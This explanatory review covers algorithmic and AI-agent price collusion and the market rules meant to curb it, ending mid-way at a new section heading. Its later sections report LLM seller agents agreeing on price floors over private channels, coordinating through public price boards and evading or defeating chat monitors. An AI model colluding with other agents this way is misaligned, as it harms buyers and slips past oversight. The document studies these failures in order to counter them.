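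The AI traders reached this outcome in two ways. The first was the threat of punishment, as in ordinary tacit collusion, but this worked only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. The second was shared learning biases, which Dou and co-authors call "artificial stupidity". The traders all learned to be too cautious in the same way, and this could continue even in an efficient market. This second mechanism doesn't require traders to watch or punish each other, so an interaction rule that makes punishment harder may not affect it.

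Market makers that learn can also keep prices uncompetitive. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Cont and Xiong (2024) in which competing market makers trained with deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level.

In some cases the incentive comes from how an agent's owner measures success. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models one market maker and one trader, each trying to maximize the market value of its cash and shares. The market maker controls how far each trade moves the price, and the trader decides how much to buy or sell. Both own shares, so both look richer when the price rises. The paper proves that agents learning separately can drive the price persistently above the level that outside news would justify.

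Their model already runs in fixed rounds, so dividing time into rounds is not enough to prevent this kind of overpricing. But the model treats each side of the market as a single agent, so it cannot show whether competition within each side would help. Changing what the agents maximize would address the incentive more directly, but that changes the agents rather than the rules they interact under.

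Agents that plan ahead may find other ways to coordinate. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could together manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A speculator could push the price up, then sell to these investors at the higher price. This would be more active coordination than reacting too weakly to information.

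### How tick size affects competition

The tick size is the smallest amount by which a price can change, so a market maker that wants to undercut a rival must improve its price by at least one tick.

If a market maker breaks even by selling at £10.003 and the tick is 1p, it can offer £10.01 and make 0.7p a share. A rival could undercut it only by selling at £10.00, at a loss. The large tick protects a profit margin even if nobody colludes. With a tick of 0.1p, rivals could undercut each other until almost none of that margin remained.

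Onger and Foscari (2026) proved a version of this result for market makers that learn, in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*. As the tick shrinks, the market makers' average prices over time approach the competitive level. The proof covers programs with "no internal regret", meaning that in the long run they could not have done noticeably better by replacing every instance of one quote with another. Onger and Foscari chose this type partly because related methods are known to rule out some collusive outcomes. Because the result depends on how the agents learn, a small tick may not be enough with other kinds of agents.

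A very small tick could also make signaling easier, because traders could use the extra digits as a code, as in the US spectrum auctions and Alberta's electricity market. The FCC's preset bids limited the digits available to bidders, much as a large tick would. An exchange may therefore have to choose between encouraging small price cuts and making coded messages harder to send.

Onger and Foscari also found that competitive spreads widen with volatility. An exchange that uses wide spreads to detect collusion would have to account for volatility, or it might penalize market makers for responding normally to risk.

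### Whether batch auctions would make collusion harder

Budish and colleagues designed batch auctions to stop speed races, and the Taiwan studies measured trading conditions, not collusion, so this evidence does not settle whether batch auctions would also stop AI traders from colluding. They could plausibly make collusion either harder or easier.

A batch auction could make collusion harder by hiding orders until it clears, because a trader that breaks a collusive arrangement could win the whole batch before its rivals respond. But a delay of a tenth of a second is far too short to deter patient traders from colluding, unless it also makes it harder for learning agents to discover that rivals retaliate.

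Common clearing times could also help traders coordinate. Every trader would act on the same schedule and see each result at the same moment, as Perth's petrol retailers did. Bundling results could also cause fewer false alarms about traders deviating. Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations of simultaneous pricing give another reason for caution.

Alberta's electricity market also cleared offers together at one price, yet companies there still behaved in ways that looked like coordination. They could study every individual offer, whereas Taiwan's exchange published only the volume traded in each auction and the total unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side. Those totals would make it harder for traders to identify and punish a particular rival.

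A batch auction meant to discourage collusion should therefore publish totals rather than individual orders. That could weaken collusion that relies on punishment, but it would do less about agents that share the same learning biases. Traders' mistakes can cancel out when those mistakes are independent, but the 2026 survey warns that agents trained on similar data or running the same model may make the same ones. If they all buy too little, clearing their orders together will still produce a price that is too low. Limiting how many traders use the same model would address the cause of these shared mistakes more directly.

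## Learning algorithms as sellers: update timing, ranking rules and auction formats

Most of the simulated sellers that economists use to study algorithmic pricing learn by trial and error, as Dou and co-authors' AI traders did. The usual method is Q-learning, which is simple enough that researchers can change one market rule, rerun the market hundreds of times and inspect what the sellers learned.

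### How Q-learning sellers come to collude

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognize and a column for each price it can charge. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the present and future profit from charging price a in situation s. After each round, the seller revises only the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best entry in the next situation]

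The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ again measures patience.

Suppose the entry for a price is 6.0, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The seller charges that price, earns 0.33 and reaches a situation where its best entry is 6.2. The new entry is 0.9 × 6.0 + 0.1 × (0.33 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.02. Now suppose the seller tries a lower price that also has an entry of 6.0. It earns 0.36 at once, but the rival retaliates, and the best entry in the next situation is only 5.5. The entry for the lower price falls to about 5.96. Over many rounds, such small changes can teach the seller to avoid price cuts. To fill in its table, the seller also has to explore by sometimes charging a random price. Experimenters usually make exploration rarer as the simulation goes on.

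In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two of these sellers in a market for similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The sellers could not communicate, and their only goal was their own profit.

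The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and it averaged 0.85 over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three or more people rarely colluded tacitly, although some later groups colluded about as much as the algorithms did.

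To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for one round. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the price-cutting seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. The sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme. Most of the collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the sellers' memory or gave future profit little weight.

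### Random update times

Calvano's sellers all changed their prices at the same time. Real sellers rarely do this unless a rule such as FuelWatch requires it, so Conjeaud and colleagues let each of two Q-learning sellers change its price only at its own random times. A seller's next chance to change its price is equally likely to come at any moment, however long ago its last one came.

Whenever one seller updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q. The two clocks are independent when q is 0, and all updates are simultaneous when q is 1. The researchers varied q in three settings that differed in the information a seller had when it chose a price.

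| What the seller knows | Simultaneous updates (q = 1) | Independent updates (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No past prices | Prices alternate between high and low phases, and profits are supracompetitive | Profits are close to competitive |
| Its own last price and the rival's average price since then | High profits, and the sellers punish price cuts | Profits are barely above those of sellers that price at random, with hardly any punishment |
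| Its own last price and the rival's current price | High profits, and the sellers punish price cuts | Profits stay very high, and the sellers still punish price cuts |

For sellers without memory, Conjeaud and colleagues treated any collusion index below 0.043 as competitive, because a market with a limited set of prices can reach that level without collusion. In the other two settings, they also forced price cuts and compared the responses with those of untrained algorithms. If a computer could not tell the two apart, the sellers had probably not learned to punish price cuts.

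Most of the prices the sellers could choose were above the competitive one, so even random pricing is profitable. A rough calculation from the demand model puts its index between 0.4 and 0.5. Independent clocks therefore seem to have removed the punishment in this setting without bringing average prices down to the competitive level. The researchers ran only ten simulations for each value of q in the two settings with memory, compared with Calvano's 1,000 sessions.

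Sellers without memory cannot punish anyone, so their high prices need another explanation. Suppose each can charge only a high or a low price. While both charge the high price, its entry in each seller's table rises. Eventually one seller tries the low price and gains customers, and both end up charging it. Their profits fall, and so does the entry for the low price. Sellers revise only the entry for the price they charge, so the entry for the high price still reflects the time when both were charging it. Once the entry for the low price drops below the entry for the high price, both sellers return to the high price together.

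*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyzes this process mathematically. The process depends on the out-of-date entry. If the sellers could also work out what the high price would have earned while the rival was charging the low one, the entry for the high price would fall and they would keep pricing competitively.

Independent clocks break the cycle when sellers try to return to the high price. The first seller to return does so alone, loses its customers and learns that the high price is bad. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by letting two sellers make 100,000 simultaneous updates and then making their clocks independent. The sellers stopped returning to high prices together and charged the low price most of the time.

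A seller can punish a rival's price cut without updating at the same time as the rival, but it has to notice the cut. This is probably why it makes such a difference whether the seller knows the rival's current price or only its average price since the last update. Suppose the rival charges 1.80 for nine-tenths of the time between the seller's updates and then cuts to 1.50. The average is 1.77, only 0.03 below the old price, while the current price is 0.30 below it. When both sellers always update together, the rival's price cannot change between updates, so the average and the current price are the same.

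These results suggest two rules for a marketplace that processes its sellers' price changes. It could carry out the changes at random, independent times, and it could give sellers average prices over time instead of live prices. The first rule may do little without the second, since sellers that see current prices collude even when they update independently. Software that reprices whenever a rival does would also make updates nearly simultaneous again. Sellers can get around the second rule by collecting current prices from any website that shows them to shoppers, which is why Conjeaud and colleagues suggest regulating automated price collection. Averages are not always safe either, as the Danish concrete bulletins showed.

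Another proposal is to add noise to the prices themselves, so that sellers cannot be sure what a rival has done. Noise in demand had a limited effect in Calvano's experiment, where random shocks that sellers could not see before setting their prices lowered the index from 0.85 to 0.80, and larger shocks to 0.70. These sellers could still see each other's past prices exactly, so noise in the prices might do more. But Conjeaud and colleagues cite a later study by Calvano's team as evidence that algorithmic collusion can also survive imperfect monitoring. A marketplace would also have to add the noise only to the data it gives sellers, since shoppers need to know the real price.

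### Alternating moves and unequal speeds

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that took turns changing their prices, each responding only to the other's current price. With few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price and punished any cut. They fell into price cycles like those at Perth's petrol stations more often as the number of possible prices grew, but the average price was still above the competitive level.

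These sellers colluded even though they never updated at the same time, which fits Conjeaud's finding about current prices. Taking turns may even help sellers collude, because each is committed to its price until its next turn. So a rule that only keeps sellers from moving at the same time is not enough to prevent collusion.

Sellers that reprice at different speeds can reach high prices without colluding. Brown and MacKay (2020), whose work Klein describes, study a model in which firms commit to pricing algorithms and choose how often to update them. The firms choose different speeds, and the slower one becomes the price leader. The slower firm has less to gain from cutting its price because the faster firm will respond almost at once. Brown and MacKay also present online retail price data consistent with the model.

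A difference in update speed can raise prices substantially. In Calvano's market, the competitive price is 1.47 when both sellers move at the same time. A slow seller that anticipates its rival's best response would charge about 1.64, and the fast seller would then charge about 1.55. The collusion index would be about 0.38, even though neither seller threatens the other and each maximizes its own profit.

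A marketplace could prevent this by letting every seller reprice equally often. But setting common update times would create the simultaneous updates that helped Conjeaud's sellers collude. The marketplace could avoid both problems by letting each seller reprice at independent random times, with the same average frequency for all, as long as sellers could not see each other's current prices.

### Steering buyers to the cheapest sellers

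Online marketplaces decide which sellers each shopper sees, so they can reward price cuts directly. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied two ways of doing this. The simpler is price-directed prominence, which shows shoppers only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers.

This rule works well if sellers compete, because each has to undercut the others to be seen. But it gives shoppers less choice, and the 2020 working paper version of *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* proves that the rule leaves shoppers worse off if sellers collude fully despite it. In Calvano's two-seller market, for example, if the marketplace showed only the cheaper seller and the two competed, the price would fall to cost and consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond what they pay) would rise by about 40%. If they colluded fully, the price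 would fall only from 1.93 to 1.80, and consumer surplus would drop by about 11% because shoppers could no longer choose between the products.

Patient sellers can keep colluding under this rule. When shoppers see only one of n sellers, collusion holds as long as δ is at least 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as for sellers of identical products. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, the rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the reduced choice. Where consumers did gain, their surplus sometimes rose by more than 35%.

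The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, also takes past prices into account. A seller that cuts its price keeps its prominent position in later rounds unless it raises the price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.10, for example, a seller that has cut its price to 1.60 keeps its position until a rival goes below 1.50. A rival that retaliates with a price of 1.55 does not take that position. Punishing a price cut therefore costs rivals more and does less damage, which makes cutting prices more attractive.

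In theory, this rule makes collusion unsustainable even when sellers are almost infinitely patient, which a short delay in releasing price data does not do. In the 2020 simulations, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. Johnson and colleagues add that the rule makes it harder for sellers to take turns serving customers and share the profits.

The rule has to treat sellers unequally, since a seller that has not cut its price loses prominence even if it later matches another's cut. It also works less well when sellers' costs differ, because a seller with low costs will often have the lowest price without trying harder to compete, and the rule would reward it anyway. Adjusting for costs would require information that a marketplace may not have.

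The marketplace could instead use a learning algorithm to find a ranking rule. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Lepore and colleagues did this for the "buy box", the part of a shopping page that promotes particular offers. The learned rules prevented collusion among simulated sellers. They also still served consumers well when sellers behaved differently from those in training or had costs outside the training range.

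*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a version for sellers whose costs the marketplace cannot see. The marketplace first commits to a rule that sets a ceiling for each pair of prices, and the sellers then learn how to price under that rule. Shoppers see every seller whose price is at or below the ceiling. The same rule has to work whether sellers' costs are low or high, but a ceiling low enough to keep low-cost sellers' prices down could exclude high-cost sellers.

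A marketplace may not want the most competitive rule. Johnson and colleagues found that rules that help consumers can also raise the marketplace's profit, depending on how it earns its money. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per sale earns more when lower prices increase sales, but one that takes a percentage of each sale may lose more from the lower prices than it gains from the extra sales.

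### Guaranteeing sales to a seller that cuts its price

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) proposes protecting a seller that cuts its price with advance orders instead of a better ranking. A marketplace or an independent buyers' group collects promises from customers to buy at a price well below the recent one. It then offers these orders as a block to any seller willing to supply them at that price. If rivals retaliate, the seller still has guaranteed sales.

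In one of Banerjee's examples, petrol stations with a cost of 1.00 have been charging 1.80, and buyers commit half of their purchases for five rounds at 1.56. A station that undercuts its rivals would normally earn 0.20 a round during the price war that follows. With the advance orders, it earns 0.38 a round, which is half of 0.20 from ordinary sales plus half of 0.56 from the advance orders.

Banerjee tested the idea on sellers that used neural networks instead of tables, in a market with the same costs and demand as Calvano's. The average price fell from 1.646 to 1.565, which closed 47% of the gap to the competitive price. When one seller had higher costs than the other, the scheme closed about 36% of the gap.

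The advance orders were active at some point in only 10 of the 100 test runs, so they cannot have lowered the average price much directly. The sellers had no information about the scheme, but they had apparently learned in training that punishment no longer worked well. When Banerjee forced one seller to make a qualifying price cut, that seller lost money without the scheme and gained with it.

The scheme still left prices about 6% above the competitive level. It worked best when buyers committed 40–50% of their purchases for more than one round, and small shares had little effect. Companies that buy fuel or medicines regularly might be able to make such commitments, but they are hard to imagine for most online shopping.

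### Auction formats and telling losers the winning bid

In an auction, all bidders effectively move at once, so the auctioneer cannot make them move at independent times. But it can choose how much the winner pays and what the losers find out. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested both choices with Q-learning bidders that did not remember earlier bids.

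Two bidders competed repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction. The competitive bid is 0.95 in both. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format but 0.24 in the first-price format. Standard theory of repeated auctions gives little reason to expect such a difference.

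Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference between the two auction formats to what a winning bidder learns. In a first-price auction, a bidder that wins with 0.60 against 0.30 can save money by lowering its bid to 0.35, so the two bids tend to meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid. They also tested other explanations, for example by starting both formats at bids of 0.40. The second-price bidders moved up to the competitive bid, while the first-price bidders stayed low.

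Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won almost eliminated the problem, and first-price bids rose to about 0.90. Suppose two bidders both bid 0.30 until one moves to 0.40 and the other eventually follows. Each still wins half the time, but its average profit per auction has dropped from 0.35 to 0.30. Its profit estimate for bidding 0.30 still reflects the earlier, more profitable period, so both bidders tend to drift back. If they are told the winning bid, they can calculate that 0.30 would now win nothing and update that estimate without trying the bid.

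Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. The simulations suggest that sharing it may have offset some of the risk of the first-price format, but they do not show what happened in Google's auctions.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders with a memory could use the same disclosure to monitor each other and take turns winning. In Alberta's electricity market, detailed information about rivals' offers seems to have helped sellers more than it helped competition. The disclosure is therefore safest where bidders use it only to judge their own past bids, but an auctioneer cannot easily check whether they do.

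The second-price format has a similar weakness. It stopped collusion among bidders without memory, but it makes collusion easier than the first-price format does for bidders that can remember whose turn it is to win. Suppose two bidders take turns winning. The one whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and pay only 0.05, because the other bids 0.05. If the other bidder tried to win out of turn, it would have to pay about 0.95, so it has almost nothing to gain. With very small bid steps, even extremely impatient bidders could sustain this arrangement. In a first-price auction, the discount factor δ would have to be at least 0.62.

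Adding participants helped, though not always by much. With a third learning bidder, low bids were harder to sustain, but they returned when the researchers made the bidders more patient. When the researchers instead added an outsider that bid at random between 0 and 1, the learning bidders mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65 in the first-price auction, although 0.50 would have been more profitable for the pair. A minimum price of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but otherwise changed the pattern little.

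### Is this collusion or poor learning?

Some economists doubt that these simulated sellers are really colluding, and Conjeaud and colleagues summarize several of their objections. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the seemingly collusive prices to a lack of exploration, meaning the algorithms stop experimenting before they find out that a lower price would be more profitable. A later paper by Abada and co-authors found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning sellers punish price increases as well as price cuts, which would be unusual for a cartel.

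Eschenbaum and co-authors (2022) point out that two algorithms that learn together can adapt closely to each other's habits. They found that Q-learning sellers did not price collusively when they had trained outside the environment in which they later operated. A company that trains its software before using it may therefore not get the high prices seen in a simulation with a single fixed partner.

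Learning is also slow. At mid-range settings, Calvano's sellers typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 19 months if they reprice every minute or 97 years if they reprice every hour. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning learns collusive strategies too slowly to matter for a firm's goals, and that the simulations assume rivals are committed to the same algorithm.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They found that prices began to rise long before learning was complete, and that more exploration tended to bring sellers closer to optimal play. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy alone. In the rest, the losses from imperfect play were usually tiny. It is therefore hard to attribute all of the collusion to poor exploration. But these results do not show that the sellers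 would collude with an unfamiliar partner, and a company could choose a better algorithm.

The German petrol data still suggest that real pricing programs raise prices when they interact, even if the mechanism differs from the one between Q-learning sellers.

The criticism affects some rules more than others. Random clocks for sellers without memory and winning-bid disclosure for bidders without memory each correct a specific learning error. Either rule will bring little benefit if companies use software that does not make the error it corrects, and disclosure could help more capable bidders collude. The case for dynamic prominence and advance orders is stronger because they make retaliation less effective for any seller that relies on it, however the seller learned to do so. The size of their benefits is still uncertain because the sellers in those tests also learned together.

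The most worrying partner for a seller's algorithm may be a copy of the same software. Sellers that buy from one supplier could end up with algorithms that trained together. Before adopting a rule, a marketplace should test it both on algorithms that trained together and on algorithms that trained separately, including some that use different learning methods.

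## Language-model sellers: what closing the message channel does

Q-learning sellers may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. LLM agents, which run on large language models and act over many steps, could collude much sooner because their models have already learned about cartels and price wars from training text, and the agents can discuss both with their rivals. The obvious interaction rule is to stop the agents from talking to each other.

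Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in a Bertrand market with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private back channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

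Anthropic also ran the market without any direct channels. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed what everyone was charging.

Sellers with the same costs may charge the same price even when they compete hard, so matching prices don't prove collusion. How far the prices were above 10 also matters, but Anthropic doesn't report this or the number of runs. It describes the behavior as collusion in both cases, but its results don't show whether closing the back channel lowered prices.

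### How a price list can replace messages

An agent could propose a higher price by posting it on the board, and the others could accept by matching it. If an agent later cut its price, the others would see which one had done it and by how much.

Suppose three sellers pay $10 a unit, and customers buy 30 units a round from whoever is cheapest, as long as the price is no more than $15. If all three charge $15, each sells 10 units and earns $50. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 sells all 30 and earns almost $150, about $100 more. But if its rivals see the cut and charge $10 for the next two rounds, it loses the $100 it gained. With eight sellers the temptation is greater, but collusion can still hold if each values profit in the next round at least 88% as much as profit in this one.

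US airlines made proposals in a similar way, by raising fares on weekends, after they could no longer use footnotes and ticket dates to do so. An agent that raises its price first also risks losing sales, but only for one round if its rivals follow.

Other experiments without a message channel suggest that the threat of retaliation can keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes work by Fish and co-authors on two GPT-4 sellers that could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and each seller tended to follow its rival's last move. The researchers then reran finished runs from an earlier round, replacing one seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war. That seller charged significantly more than it had the first time.

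The effect depends on the prompt and the model. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with one prompt and 29% with the other.

Sellers that run on the same model might also settle on the same high price without any signal, even if they could not see the board, because they may reason alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave a branch of their code exactly the same name.

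### Later or coarser listings

If sellers use the board as a message channel, the next rule to try is publishing listings late or only as averages. Anthropic did not test this.

In the example with three sellers, if one cheated, the other two would notice despite a delay because they would immediately lose all their sales. But neither would know which rival had cut its price or what it was now charging, so neither could match the new price exactly. A delay may therefore do more to prevent matching than detection. Where products differ, a price cut takes only some of the rivals' customers, so they could mistake the lost sales for weak demand.

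*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of hidden prices. It put LLM agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning, where the competitive price for two sellers is $1.47. The agents could not send messages. When both saw all past prices, they settled about 22% above the competitive price. Hiding the rival's prices from one of them reduced this markup to 7%. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and did not respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival eventually stopped trying and undercut it at $1.55.

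Hiding prices had a much smaller effect with another model. Two GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price with full data and 42% more when one had no data on its rival. Even the lower figure is above the monopoly price, which would maximize the sellers' joint profit, so collusion alone cannot explain it. The test also hid prices from only one seller, while a marketplace rule would hide them from every seller.

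In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each period. Agents that received summaries of past periods and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 periods moved toward the competitive price. This fits the case for coarser data, but the second group also chose a range of prices with probabilities attached instead of a single price, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

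Each seller would also make these choices for its own software. In some markets where the two kinds of agent competed, the one with the full history kept its price high and the other charged slightly less, so both prices stayed above cost. A marketplace that wanted the benefit of coarser data would probably have to impose it on every seller.

More detailed market information can make agents demand higher prices even when they meet only once and cannot retaliate. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran one-round auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they achieved about 95% of the possible gains from trade. When they knew the exact figures, they achieved 64%, because sellers asked for more than buyers offered and trades fell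 through. But exact information helped some models in a different trading game, so giving agents less precise information will not improve every market.

LLM agents could also get around such a rule, as Q-learning sellers could, by reading the current prices that a website shows to shoppers.

### The number and mix of sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the participants. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

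The study compared every result with the two-seller competitive price, which gave increases of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% for two, three, four and five sellers. Because the competitive price falls as sellers join, the table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the study's demand formula.

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Difference | Average rounds until prices settled |
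|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | Did not settle within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged more than two did, and their price of $2.00 is the monopoly price for a market of three by the same formula. Adding a fourth seller lowered prices a lot, but only to about the same markup over the competitive price as with two. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round, so their average price was probably higher. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed to emerge with five sellers. The sellers did not reach a stable common price, but customers were still paying more than they would under full competition.

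Anthropic reports collusion in markets with up to eight agents, which is another reason not to rely on a large number of agents alone to prevent it. Its agents ran on different models, and some could talk to each other.

Mixing different kinds of seller often worked better than adding more of the same kind:

- **Different goals:** When one of two sellers cared only about immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level.
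- **Different algorithms:** An LLM agent and a trained Q-learning seller never settled on a common price. The lower of their final prices was 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning, and 8% if it was still learning.
- **Different model sizes:** Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large models. The larger model set the price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

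A marketplace that limited how many sellers used the same software might therefore gain little if sellers switched to another size of the same model. The marketplace would need sellers to use software that learns or reasons differently, which is harder to define in a rule and to check.

### Chat, pressure and an overseer

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports prices both with and without a message channel, which Anthropic did not do. Five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot a round. The price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The researchers treated $90 as the competitive price.

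In the main version, each seller could send one message a round to all the others. In other versions, the researchers removed the chat, or kept it and added pressure, an overseer or both. The pressure was a message from the seller's chief executive threatening to shut the seller down if its profit margins were too low. The overseer was another model that monitored the chat and could restrict it after finding collusion.

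| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Chat, pressure and overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is total profit divided by the average margin over the $80 cost. It suggests sellers with chat held out for higher prices and lost many of their sales. If so, chat hurt buyers more than the $2.81 rise in the average price implies. Their total gain would have fallen from roughly $980 to $410, mostly because they bought less. Sellers seem to have earned less as well.

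These differences in price and profit are uncertain. There were ten sessions with chat and ten without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap for both measures. The sellers' asking prices are stronger evidence that chat increased coordination. With chat, they stayed above $90 on average and became more alike, while without chat they averaged above $90 only in about the first ten rounds.

Pressure had a much clearer effect than chat. It raised the average price by almost $6, and adding the overseer under pressure made practically no difference. Without pressure, the overseer lowered the price to about the same level as removing the chat did. The overseer also gave advance warning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the monitoring or the restriction.

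This market is a poor test of whether sellers will undercut each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which reused the market, points out that no seller gains by undercutting when there are as many buyers as sellers and each trades only one lot a round. In that experiment, the researchers wiped the sellers' memory and chat after 20 rounds and removed the pressure to keep margins high. The sellers read the public record of past trades and kept to the last price for the remaining ten rounds. That price was well above $90 in only one of the five sessions, so the record preserved low prices as well as high ones.

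### Plans that agents do not carry out

Private channels can also matter when agents are supposed to work together. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents on tasks such as dividing up work on a software project. All the agents shared a public channel. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private one, without suggesting that they use it to collude.

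The researchers measured the result in two ways. Another model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They also calculated how much closer the pair came to their best possible results than the rest of the team did, which they called the coalition advantage.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion score by 0.51 points on average. This is a small change on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The coalition advantage did not detectably increase. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance.

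Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't benefit them. Two Kimi K2 agents, for example, gained little even when instructed to collude. To check whether other agents had taken the best tasks first, the researchers let the pair choose before everyone else. The pair still gained little, although better choices were available.

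A monitor that reads only messages could therefore flag plans that do no harm, and one that checks only results could miss agents that try to collude but are not yet good at it. Some models may already be better at it. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel did increase the coalition advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because it showed a large effect in the first test. They also could not tell whether the pair benefited from secrecy or from having more room to talk.

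An alternative to closing the private channel is to disclose the plans agents make on it. In 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, the researchers had a model read the private messages and report any joint plans on the public channel. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### The cost of closing channels

Agents also use channels for things their users want. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without any other way to coordinate, they started programs that requested access 30 times a second and flooded the system. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

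Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the loss is hard to measure. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share the queue, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Communication did not help in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

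A forum may help more when agents can divide up the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in software. They built tools, specialized in different kinds of flaw and found 266. Agents working alone found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The two methods were about equally efficient in code that both searched, but they had only 12 flaws in common, so the forum led to discoveries that the separate agents missed.

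The job queue could also work without a forum. Its operator could limit how often each agent may ask, or give each one a numbered place in line. Where agents need to talk, an operator could give them a channel for that task and have a monitor read it. Sellers on a marketplace might use such a channel to report technical faults, but they could also use it to agree on price floors, as Anthropic's agents did within three rounds.

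## Enforced penalties and new entrants compared with written prohibitions

Interaction rules can also make collusion less profitable. A marketplace can fine sellers that collude, or bring in another seller that does not join them. A cheaper alternative is to forbid collusion in each agent's prompt. Two experiments from 2026 compared these approaches on LLM sellers, and in both the written prohibition was less effective.

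### How two firms divide a market

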